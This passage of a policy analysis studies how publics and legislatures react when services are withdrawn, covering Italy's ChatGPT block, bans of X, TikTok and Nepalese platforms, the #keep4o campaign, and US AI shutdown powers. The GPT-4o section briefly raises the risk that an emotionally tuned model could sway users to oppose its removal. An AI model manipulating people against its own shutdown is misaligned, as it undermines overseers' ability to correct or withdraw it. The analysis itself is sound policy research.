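A reasonable planning assumption is that unity lasts one to three months after a crisis. The strongest American rally on record held for 16 weeks, and the next-largest stayed at its peak for about three weeks. Austrians' trust was almost back to normal within a few months of the pandemic's start, and Americans' trust fell fastest in the pandemic's first spring. This estimate is rough because the studies measured different things and none of them involved AI. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 lasted 18 days, which is shorter than the low end of the range.

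An emergency order can remain in effect after public support fades. People continued distancing, though less than before, long after trust had begun to fall, and a company must obey a valid order however unpopular it becomes. But legislators may respond to the loss of support by limiting the powers behind such orders, as many American states later did with health officials' powers.

Unity could easily be shorter-lived after an AI incident. New COVID-19 cases and deaths kept reminding people why the rules existed, but a model that has been switched off provides no such reminders. Critics would probably speak up within hours, and some could be from the president's own party. The developer would probably offer a milder fix, as Anthropic did in June. If rival services stayed online, users of the suspended one would wonder why only theirs was shut off.

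A narrow order might last longer, because people who have lost nothing have little reason to demand its repeal. Another incident could also restore some support. Dutch support for COVID-19 measures roughly rose and fell with the severity of the pandemic, and part of the small recovery in distancing in late 2020 coincided with rising deaths.

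## How do people react when a government removes a digital service?

Withdrawing an AI service would take away something people use, whereas most pandemic orders restricted what people did. Governments have done this with digital services before. The closest precedent is Italy in 2023, where a regulator's order led OpenAI to block ChatGPT for four weeks. People complained, but the block did not cause a crisis. Brazil's block of the social network X in 2024 became part of a bitter political fight, and a social media ban in Nepal in 2025 helped bring down the government.

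### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The order relied on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets national authorities temporarily restrict data processing. Liguori and Foco (2023) list four complaints in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*: OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no proper legal basis for training its models on that data, sometimes produced false information about people, and did not check users' ages. The investigation followed a data breach involving users' conversations.

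OpenAI could not serve Italian users without processing their data, so it blocked access from Italy. As with the US order to Anthropic in June 2026, the company cut off access itself, and users did not have to comply with anything.

The Garante and OpenAI negotiated quickly. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) contains nine requirements, and the regulator agreed to suspend its order once OpenAI met the first seven. These included explaining how it used people's data, letting them object, and asking users for their age. Anyone could therefore see from the second week what would end the block. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023).

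The Garante is independent of the government, and the deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, called its decision "disproportionate" (iTnews Asia, *Italian minister says country's ban on ChatGPT is excessive*). The dispute therefore did not pit the government against the opposition. Blitz Quotidiano reported that entrepreneurs and academics started a petition to restore ChatGPT and update the rules on AI.

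The polling firm SWG questioned 800 Italian adults online from 12 to 14 April, while ChatGPT was blocked in Italy. According to SWG's *Radar* (2023), 81% agreed that ChatGPT should follow privacy rules if it operates in Italy, and 72% agreed that it would be right to suspend it internationally for a few months so that institutions could study the risks. But 65% also thought that Italian users would suffer badly if only Italy suspended it. Many people seem to have objected more to Italy being singled out than to a suspension itself.

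That 72% is weaker evidence than it seems, because only 11% of respondents had ever used ChatGPT and 40% did not know what it was. Among those who had used it, support for an international suspension was 50%. The sample included fewer than 100 users, so this figure is imprecise, but it is plausible that users were less supportive. A similar block in 2026 would affect far more people, and support for it would probably be closer to 50%.

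### What the block did to programmers

Programmers were among the first people to use ChatGPT for work, and many leave a public record of their work on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. In an early estimate, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* that Italian programmers affiliated with an organisation were about half as likely as usual to release software in the first two working days after Italy blocked ChatGPT.

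Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that result with a later and larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They compared more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the block and four after it began. Italians' overall output did not change significantly, but they closed fewer "issues" (bug reports and requests from other users). Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely than usual to produce something in the first two working days of the block, though the increase then shrank. One possible reason is that the ChatGPT of early 2023 often made coding mistakes that beginners were slow to notice.

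A few days may be too short to see the harm. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for about four months, including the whole block. They estimated that losing ChatGPT reduced programmers' productivity by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. They also concluded that ChatGPT had increased beginners' productivity the most, while Kreitmeir and Raschky found that beginners briefly did better without it. The longer study is more relevant to a shutdown that lasts for weeks, but four months also allows more time for something else to change in only one of the countries.

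Even the larger estimate is modest. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code, and ChatGPT was only four months old when the block began. People now rely on AI for much more of their work, so a comparable loss would probably have a larger effect.

Some Italians looked for a way around the block. On the first working day, searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make users appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale of search interest. The increase faded over the next three days. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found about 9% more users of Tor bridges, hard-to-block entry points to a network that hides people's locations. Neither measure shows how many people reached ChatGPT.

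Users could get around the order only because ChatGPT was still running elsewhere. A VPN would not help if the developer switched a model off worldwide, as Anthropic did in June 2026. A government that can enforce an order only within its own territory should expect some of the most skilled users there to get around it within days.

### Brazil's block of X

On 30 August 2024, Alexandre de Moraes, a justice of Brazil's Supreme Court, ordered a nationwide block of X because the company had defied court orders and had no legal representative in the country. The block lasted until 8 October. Moraes had previously told X to suspend accounts he accused of spreading disinformation or attacking democracy, many of which belonged to supporters of former president Jair Bolsonaro. X's owner, Elon Musk, accused him of censorship.

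In a Real Time Big Data survey of about 1,200 Brazilians, 72% opposed the suspension of X and 13% supported it, according to Jornal da Fronteira's *Pesquisa sobre suspensão do X no Brasil*. A larger share, 84%, opposed the daily fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for anyone who used a VPN to reach X.

Political leaders split along the usual partisan lines. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva defended the court, while Bolsonaro and his supporters held a large rally in São Paulo on 7 September and demanded Moraes's impeachment. The survey's overall figures do not show how much the two camps' voters differed, and a single poll is weak evidence on such a contentious subject.

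After X returned, political debate there recovered to its earlier volume, according to *Após queda no volume de postagens, debate político no X retoma*, an analysis by the Brazilian research institution FGV. Two of the debate's main themes were a possible Bolsonaro victory in 2026 and claims that Moraes was running a judicial dictatorship. The posts came from people who had gone back to X, so they don't represent Brazilians in general. But they suggest that the block didn't permanently move the debate elsewhere, and that Bolsonaro's supporters could use the block as evidence for a grievance they already had.

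Yet most people complied. Gazeta do Povo reported a survey in which 5.6% of respondents said they had kept using X through a VPN and the rest said they had stopped. Some may have lied, since using a VPN to reach X carried a ruinous fine. But even if the true share of evaders was several times higher, many more people complied with the ban than approved of it. This was mainly because network operators blocked access to X, and for most users getting around the block was not worth the trouble or the risk.

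### Support for a TikTok ban

Brazilians and Italians lost a service suddenly, whereas Americans discussed a ban on TikTok for about two years. TikTok is a video app whose Chinese owner, ByteDance, worried politicians in both parties. The Pew Research Center repeatedly asked Americans whether they supported a ban. The table combines Pew's results for early 2025 (Pew Research Center) with earlier ones reported by CNN (2023), the Press Herald and NewsNation, in *Support for TikTok ban declining among US adults*.

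| Support for a ban | March 2023 | Autumn 2023 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 50% | 38% | 34% |
| Republicans | 60% | 50% | 39% |
| Democrats | 43% | 29% | 30% |

Each party's figures include independents who lean towards it. Overall support was already 32% in the summer of 2024, so it had stopped falling by early 2025. Many former supporters of the ban became unsure rather than opposed. Opposition rose only from 22% to 32% over the two years, and a third of adults had no opinion at the end.

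The changes suggest that voters were not simply following their leaders. Support for a ban among Republicans fell by 10 points in 2023, while Republican politicians were still campaigning for one. Donald Trump, who had tried to ban TikTok in 2020, did not publicly oppose a ban until March 2024. The next month, large majorities of both parties in Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell the app or lose access to the US market, and President Joe Biden, a Democrat, signed it.

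Elite cues may explain more of the later decline. Between autumn 2023 and early 2025, Republican support fell by another 11 points while Democratic support barely changed, narrowing the partisan gap from 21 points to 9. Trump's reversal is a natural explanation, but Pew did not test it, and Democratic support had less room to fall.

Support for a TikTok ban depended more on whether people used the app than on their party. In 2025, 12% of users and 45% of non-users supported a ban, according to Net Influencer's summary of Pew's results, *Support for TikTok ban down 16 percent in two years*. That 33-point gap is more than three times the gap between the parties. *TikTok use grows as ban support falls* (2026) reports that the app also kept growing, which may have reduced support. AI services are spreading too, so if a government waits a few years to restrict them, more voters may stand to lose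 a service they use.

People also became less convinced of the danger. The share of adults who considered TikTok a threat to national security fell from 59% in May 2023 to 49% by early 2025 (Pew Research Center, 2025). Among opponents of a ban, 74% gave free speech as a major reason and 61% said there was not enough evidence of a threat. The US government had kept much of its evidence secret. It might want to do the same after an AI incident, especially if the details would help others repeat it. TikTok's example suggests that it would gradually lose support if it did.

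When the deadline came in January 2025, TikTok went offline for less than a day. The app returned after Trump promised to delay enforcement, and he then extended the deadline several times. Many users had already moved in protest to Xiaohongshu, another Chinese app, which the law's supporters had not intended. The episode suggests that a ban may not last even when Congress has passed it and the Supreme Court has upheld it. It doesn't show how long Americans would have tolerated a ban that was enforced.

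### Nepal's social media ban

The most dramatic reaction was in Nepal, and it is also the easiest to misread. On 4 September 2025, the government blocked 26 platforms, including Facebook, WhatsApp and YouTube, because they had not registered with the authorities. Young people protested on 8 September, and police opened fire. Nineteen people died that day. The government lifted the ban that night, but the protests grew, and the death toll eventually reached 76. Crowds set fire to parliament and other government buildings, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned on 9 September.

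The ban set off the protests, but anger about corruption and nepotism had been building for much longer. In the weeks before the ban, posts contrasting the luxurious lives of politicians' children with ordinary people's poverty had spread widely online. Banning the platforms that carried them looked like an attempt to silence critics. If the ban had been the main grievance, lifting it should have calmed people down, but by then the killings had given them another reason to protest.

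Nepal's earlier ban on TikTok supports this reading. The government banned the app in November 2023, when it had more than 2.2 million users in the country, and kept the ban until August 2024. Businesses and free-speech advocates complained, but there was no uprising. The 2025 ban covered many more services at once, including those that families used to call relatives working abroad, so its breadth may have mattered as well as its timing. In the 2026 election, parties inside and outside Oli's government lost heavily to a newer party, which suggests that voters were fed up with the whole political establishment.

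Withdrawing a chatbot would be unlikely to provoke a similar reaction on its own. The risk would be much greater if the government were already unpopular and people used the chatbot to criticise it or organise against it.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, with little notice and no way to opt out. No government was involved, and users got a newer model in exchange, but some were still distraught. They campaigned online under the hashtag #keep4o and called the new model cold and robotic. OpenAI then restored GPT-4o for paying users. It announced the end of developers' access to the model in early 2026, which revived the campaign (*Empathy Is Not What Changed*, 2026).

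*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar. Others described it as an essential part of their work, and paying customers objected to losing the right to choose their tools. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Because the posts came from a protest hashtag, the analysis can't show what the average ChatGPT user thought or what share of users cared.

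Even a small group can change a company's decision if it is vocal and pays for the product. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) argues that users' attachment to a model could make later safety updates politically or commercially damaging. After an incident, a developer might be slower to withdraw a faulty model voluntarily if it expected its most loyal customers to protest. A government order would remove the developer's choice, but those customers could then blame the government.

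The problem would be worse if a dangerous model could encourage its users to defend it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can influence them to oppose its removal. None of the GPT-4o studies shows that the model did this deliberately, but users who like an unsafe model could oppose its removal without any encouragement from it.

### What made the difference?

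The five cases differed in several ways at once.

| | Stated reason | Notice | Substitutes | Time offline | Who seemed to benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Privacy breaches | Almost none | Other AI tools | 4 weeks | No party |
| X in Brazil | Defiance of court orders | One day's ultimatum | Other social networks | 39 days | Bolsonaro's opponents |
| TikTok in the US | Chinese ownership | About 9 months | Other video apps | Under a day | No party |
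| 26 platforms in Nepal | Failure to register | One week | Few | About 4 days | Politicians under criticism |
| GPT-4o | A newer model | Almost none | GPT-5 | Days, for paying users | OpenAI |

The length of a ban does not explain how people reacted. Nepal's ban was among the shortest and had by far the worst consequences, while Italy's lasted four weeks without much unrest. Advance notice doesn't explain the reactions either, since Italians got almost none and Americans had months to turn against the TikTok ban.

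The political fights were fiercest in Brazil and Nepal, where a ban seemed to help one side silence another. This pattern is the most useful one for AI, though five cases are too few to prove it. A shutdown order would be easier to defend if it came from a body outside the partisan fight, as in Italy, and harder if the president had been feuding with the developer. Formal independence may not be enough, since Bolsonaro's supporters in Brazil saw Moraes as an opponent even though he was a judge.

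Substitutes probably helped in Italy, and they make the loss of any one service easier to bear. But GPT-4o's users rejected a substitute that OpenAI considered better, so a government can't assume people will see two chatbots as interchangeable. Nepal is the only one of the five cases in which people lost many services at once, as they would if a government had to withdraw every model of a certain strength.

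None of the removals followed a visible disaster. The breach before Italy's order exposed data but injured nobody, and the dangers that American politicians saw in TikTok were largely hypothetical, so people lost a familiar service to prevent harm most of them had never seen. Many people would probably be more willing to give up an AI system that had just shut down hospitals, so these cases may overstate the resistance a government would meet. They are more useful for predicting reactions to a precautionary order, or to one that followed an incident like the Hugging Face breach.

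## Would legislatures grant emergency powers, and would they leave them in place?

Legislators can authorize a government to remove a service regardless of how users react, and can later withdraw that authority. American legislatures have both granted and curtailed emergency powers quickly. Congress passed three of this century's largest emergency laws each within seven weeks of a crisis, and many states cut back emergency powers within about 18 months of the first COVID-19 lockdowns. By the November 2026 midterm elections, members of Congress had investigated and argued about AI but had not voted on a shutdown power.

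### What it took to win a crisis vote

| Law | Time from crisis to signature | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot Act, 2001 | 45 days after the 11 September attacks | 357 to 66 | 98 to 1 |
| Bank rescue, 2008 | 18 days after Lehman Brothers went bankrupt | 205 to 228, then 263 to 171 | 74 to 25 |
| CARES Act, 2020 | 14 days after the national emergency declaration | Voice vote | 96 to 0 |

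The Patriot Act gave police and intelligence agencies wider powers to search and wiretap. A Republican president asked for it and Democrats controlled the Senate, but leaders of both parties wanted it passed. The Justice Department had a draft ready about a week after the September 11 attacks, partly because it had wanted some of the powers for years. The danger also seemed ongoing, as a letter containing anthrax had been opened in the Senate majority leader's office ten days before the Senate voted. The law also took away nothing that most voters would notice.

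The bank rescue had almost as much support from leaders. President George W. Bush, both candidates to succeed him and the House leaders of both parties backed a $700 billion plan to buy bad assets from banks. The House still rejected it on 29 September 2008, with 133 Republicans and 95 Democrats against. Many voters saw the plan as a gift to the bankers who had caused the crisis, and every House seat was up for election five weeks later.

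Share prices fell by about 7% that day. The Senate then added tax breaks and higher insurance for bank deposits, and on 3 October the House passed the new version with 58 more votes in favour than the first had received. It's hard to say how many members switched because of the crash and how many because of the additions. Even then, more House Republicans voted against the rescue than for it.

The CARES Act was an easier vote because it sent money to most households, along with businesses and hospitals. Senate Democrats still blocked it twice, on 22 and 23 March 2020, and won more oversight of the corporate loans and more help for the unemployed before the Senate passed it 96 to 0 on 25 March.

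None of these laws closed a business or withdrew a product. In 2020, governors and health officials ordered the closures, mostly under existing laws, while Congress paid for some of the damage. The tallies are therefore better evidence that Congress can move fast than that it would vote to take away something people use. An AI shutdown law might resemble the bank rescue if voters suspected it shut down one company to help a politically connected rival.

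Congress acted in all three of these cases, but it did not expand background checks after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in December 2012. Polls found that roughly nine in ten Americans supported checks for more gun buyers, yet a proposal to require them four months later got only 54 of the 60 Senate votes it needed. By then the shooting was over, an organised minority was intensely opposed, and most Republican senators were against the proposal. Public support for AI safeguards looks similar, in that it is broad and bipartisan but rarely decides a vote.

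The comparison with 2001 or 2008 would be closer if an AI system were still disrupting hospitals while Congress debated. If the developer had already switched it off, legislators would feel less pressure, as they did after the Hugging Face breach.

### How states took powers back

Wisconsin's first stay-at-home order took effect on 25 March 2020. When Andrea Palm, the top health official in the Democratic governor's administration, extended the restrictions to late May, the Republican-led legislature sued. On 13 May, in *Wisconsin Legislature v. Palm*, the state's Supreme Court struck down nearly all of her order by 4 to 3. The majority held that Palm had skipped the procedure for making rules, which gives legislators a say, and had gone beyond what the law allowed. Some bars opened that evening. The decision was not purely partisan, since one conservative justice sided with the two liberals.

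Pennsylvania had the same combination of parties. In June 2020 its legislature voted to end Governor Tom Wolf's emergency declaration, but the state's Supreme Court ruled that Wolf could veto that decision. Legislators therefore put constitutional amendments to the voters, who narrowly approved them in May 2021. A declaration now expires after 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and a simple majority in each house can end one without the governor's consent. Legislators used the new power the following month.

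By September 2021, at least 26 states had passed laws that permanently weakened public health powers, according to Kaiser Health News. Republican legislatures passed most of them, but some legislatures acted against governors of their own party. Ohio's Republican legislature overrode a Republican governor's veto to give itself control over health orders, and New York's Democratic legislature curbed the emergency powers of Democratic governor Andrew Cuomo, who was by then facing scandals.

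A common complaint was that one official kept extending an order without asking anyone. The same complaint could easily arise with AI, since a president or agency might suspend a model and renew the suspension for months. Few voters would mind losing one new model, but a long withdrawal of ChatGPT could provoke a reaction like the one in the states.

### It matters what happens if nobody votes

Some powers last until legislators end them, and others end unless legislators renew them. Congress has tried both.

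A president's national emergency is of the first kind. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency President Trump had declared to build a wall on the Mexican border. Twelve Republican senators voted with the Democrats. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell well short of overriding him. With a veto, a president needs the support of only 34 senators or 146 representatives to keep an emergency in place. Pennsylvania's governor had a similar advantage until voters removed it.

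Congress set an expiry date for some of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers, made most of those permanent in 2006, and kept renewing the rest. The remaining temporary powers lapsed in March 2020. The Senate voted 80 to 16 that May to restore them with changes, but Trump threatened a veto and the House dropped the bill. The powers were not restored because the two chambers and the president could not agree on a text.

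An expiry date would probably make an AI shutdown power easier to pass, because hesitant members could tell voters it was temporary. It would also let opponents end a suspension by delaying its renewal. If a suspension needed a new law every 60 days, 41 senators could end it with a filibuster, whether or not the model was safe. Requiring Congress to vote by a fixed date, with filibusters and other delaying tactics barred, would avoid that problem, though the renewal could still be voted down.

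### Congress and AI before the midterms

The largest bipartisan vote on AI was in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a 10-year moratorium on state AI regulation from Trump's tax and spending bill. The moratorium would have denied federal funds for broadband and AI infrastructure to states that regulated AI. Many state officials had objected, including 17 Republican governors, as Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues report in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. In their national poll that April, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI, and party made no significant difference once they adjusted for ideology, age and other characteristics.

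The political scientists see the Senate as in line with the public. They are partly right, but fewer senators wanted AI rules than the tally suggests. Some were defending their states' right to legislate, and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. The vote also gave no government new power. Less than a year later, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte drafted a House bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

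On 10 September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI, and Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about its models' risks (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). Hawley demanded internal communications and the reasoning behind executives' decisions by 1 October. Kapko (2026) reports in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that Hawley also accused OpenAI of giving its outside investigators too little information. Both senators requested information, and neither request would have stopped a model.

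Members of Congress disagreed more once they discussed what to do. At Hawley's hearing on 30 September, members of both parties worried about falling behind China. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place". Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." The main challenge came from Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, who doubted that the Chinese government, which restricts the internet so severely, would let AI agents operate unchecked (Liu).

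Neither that split nor Hawley's position follows party lines. Hawley argued at the hearing that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor, urged senators to consider strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, when AI agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Liability might make developers more careful, but courts apply it after the harm, so it is a poor substitute for an order during an incident.

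Competition with China is also a much stronger argument against some emergency measures than others. A long halt to frontier training could reduce an American lead, but suspending one faulty model for a few weeks probably wouldn't. A senator who shares Ernst's concern could therefore support a brief suspension without contradicting herself.

### One senator's objection

Congress came closest to acting on a kill switch on 16 September, when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent. This procedure skips debate and a recorded vote, but any senator can block it, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions, and he proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI. Kennedy replied that another study could cause more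 delay.

The blocking of the AI "kill switch" bill shows only that one senator objected, though the headline of The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) makes it sound like a defeat by the whole chamber. Kennedy's assessment, reported in Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), is more informative: "There's no appetite in my caucus to do anything."

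Kennedy's bill was also milder than its nickname suggests. It would have required developers to build a shutdown switch but let them decide when to use it, so the government would not have gained the power to order a shutdown. Kennedy presumably left that power out to win Republican votes, but the bill still failed. The bipartisan House bill is considerably stronger because it would grant that power.

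Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a House Democrat from Texas, planned a bill that went further. It would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Cruz, Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican majority leader, John Thune, were still negotiating a safety bill, according to LaCasse (2026) in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Thune's involvement matters because the majority leader decides which bills reach the floor. By mid-September, none of the three bills in the news had a date for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

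AI legislation lacked the party leadership it needed to pass. Trump opposed new rules, and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, largely deferred to him. Touchberry (2026) writes in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* that Democrats generally wanted heavier regulation, but both parties were divided internally. Election-year pressure made it harder to pass anything. The only AI measure that could plausibly pass before November was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

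Congress also has a long record of inaction on technology. In 2024, a bipartisan working group recommended that the country spend at least $32 billion on AI over three years, including on safeguards, but little followed. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said in ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). He said this eight weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, so he apparently didn't consider the breach such a moment.

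### What the state votes add

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make large frontier developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In all three states, Democrats held the governorship and a large majority in both houses, so none of these laws needed Republican votes. These laws therefore can't show whether a divided legislature would pass a similar law.

New York's law still won many Republican votes. The Senate passed the original bill 58 to 1 in June 2025, when it had 41 Democrats, so at least 17 Republicans voted yes. The Assembly, which had 103 Democrats, passed it 119 to 22, so at least 16 Republicans voted yes there, though most of the opposition probably came from their party too. But requiring companies to report incidents is much less contentious than letting a governor switch off their products.

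An earlier California bill, SB 1047, came closer to an emergency measure. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it after some leading AI companies and several Democrats in Congress opposed it. A bill with a shutdown requirement can fail even when one party controls the government, because the industry has allies in both parties.

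### The votes that a federal law would need from January 2027

The midterms gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from 3 January 2027. Their Senate caucus will have 56 members, including two independents, and they will hold about 260 of the 435 House seats. Trump remains president until January 2029. Any AI bill the outgoing Congress leaves unfinished will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

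Most bills need only a simple majority in a final Senate vote, but opponents can filibuster, or prolong the debate, unless 60 senators vote to end it. Overriding a president's veto requires two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If everyone votes and Democrats stay united, they would need the following help.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
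| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | About 260 | About 30 |

Democrats could plausibly win the votes of four Republican senators. Kennedy and Hawley have backed their own AI bills, and Cruz and Thune took part in the September negotiations, although all four might reject a bill that Democrats wrote. Winning the 11 Republicans needed to override a veto would be much harder, particularly if Trump attacks the bill. Philip Wallach, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, nevertheless thinks coalitions that large no longer look inconceivable (Stevenson, 2026, *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*).

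Congress overrode Trump's veto of the annual defence bill in his first term, by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. He had vetoed it in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits over what their users post. Members of both parties considered the bill essential, and Trump had just lost an election. A shutdown power might therefore have a better chance as part of a defence or spending bill than in a separate vote.

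Trump would probably veto a general slowdown. On 29 September, he promised never to "stifle" AI and announced a voluntary agreement with AI companies that included internal and external reviews (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). His response to a narrow shutdown power is harder to predict, because he has boasted of his power over AI companies and his administration used that power in June. He might sign a bill that let the president decide when to act but veto one that gave the decision to an independent agency.

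Democrats would probably have the opposite preference. In 2001, they gave a Republican president broad powers when about nine in ten Americans approved of him. They would be much warier of letting Trump switch off a company's models, since he could use the power against a developer that had criticised him. So both parties could support a shutdown power in principle but disagree about who should hold it.

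Democrats may not hurry, either. Their leaders in the House have put healthcare and ending the war with Iran first, according to ABC News' *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare* (2026), and AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, still see a chance of a federal AI standard and tougher oversight. Oversight is easier, since a majority can hold hearings and demand documents without the president's signature. It could expose a failure or embarrass an agency that did nothing, but it can't shut down a model.

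A severe incident could change these numbers within days. The president had asked for all three crisis laws, so none faced a veto, and each received more than 60 votes in the Senate. An incident that convinced Trump to support an emergency law would remove the largest obstacle. If it convinced the public but not him, about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to help pass a law over his objection. Most House Republicans defied Bush in 2008, but they were trying to block an emergency law.

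### A parliamentary comparison

In a parliamentary system, the government normally controls a majority in the main chamber, so it rarely has to bargain with the opposition to get emergency powers. The British government introduced its Coronavirus Bill on 19 March 2020, and it became law six days later, after the House of Commons approved it without a formal vote. Ministers imposed the lockdown itself under a 1984 public health law, and the Commons did not debate the lockdown rules until May.

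Keeping the powers then depended on the governing party staying together. The Coronavirus Act required a Commons vote every six months on whether to keep its temporary provisions, and the government won these votes easily. But in December 2021, almost 100 Conservative members voted against their own government's plan to require COVID-19 passes at large venues. The plan passed by 369 to 126 because the Labour opposition supported it. A British prime minister could probably get an AI shutdown power in a week, even if the opposition objected. The prime minister would struggle to keep a shutdown order in place, however, if the government's own members turned against it and the opposition saw a chance to defeat it.

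## Who can order an AI system shut down today?

No American law expressly lets an official shut down a dangerous AI system. In June 2026 the government forced two of Anthropic's models offline by reading an export law broadly, though lawyers doubted that the law allowed this. The AI Kill Switch Act would create a clear shutdown power over the largest developers, but it is still in committee, and its wording may not cover either of the incidents its sponsors cite. The European Union can already withdraw a model from its market, but its procedure is better suited to a long dispute than to an emergency.

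### How export law became an off switch

A letter from the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The letter was secret until Bloomberg published it on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

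Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence and takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that officials had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The tool is attractive in an emergency because it takes effect within hours and needs nobody else's agreement.

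Its legal basis was much weaker. Another law firm's analysis, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies two grounds in the letter. One was a provision for interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule against exports that might help military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. But the order shut out foreigners of every nationality, including people from friendly countries such as Canada who had no connection to military intelligence.

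Commerce also had to treat using a model over the internet as an export, even though the user receives only answers and the model's weights stay on the developer's servers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export law, which suggests its members thought the department lacked that power.

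The best argument for Commerce is that a foreign competitor can imitate a model by training another one on its answers. The Harvard Law Review doubts that this is enough. Engineers can also partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, but under the rules, showing that version to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The government withdrew the controls a week later. It had already made an exception on 26 June for "certain trusted partners" using Mythos 5, and that model came back for only about 100 vetted American institutions, according to *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado, 2026). Maldonado criticises the settlement because the two sides reached it through private letters and published no standard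 for future cases.

No independent party settled the facts, so voters had to choose which side to trust on whether the shutdown was justified. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that Anthropic had refused to fix a flaw that could make Fable 5 a working cyberweapon. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic said that it had received only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known flaws.

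### Three older emergency laws

The government has other powers it could try. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a survey from the Biden years, deliberately includes some far-fetched ones but still concludes that existing law could not support a full system for licensing frontier AI. Stopping one system is a smaller task, but the three laws people mention most often are all poorly suited to it.

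The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block transactions involving foreign interests after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Treasury has used it to stop American firms from providing some cloud services to Russia. It could therefore help cut off foreign users, or a foreign developer's business in the United States. If an American company lost control of its own model at home, the president would struggle to identify the foreign threat the act requires. The act also protects "informational materials", such as books and films. Legion LegalTech argued in its lawsuit that AI models and their answers qualify.

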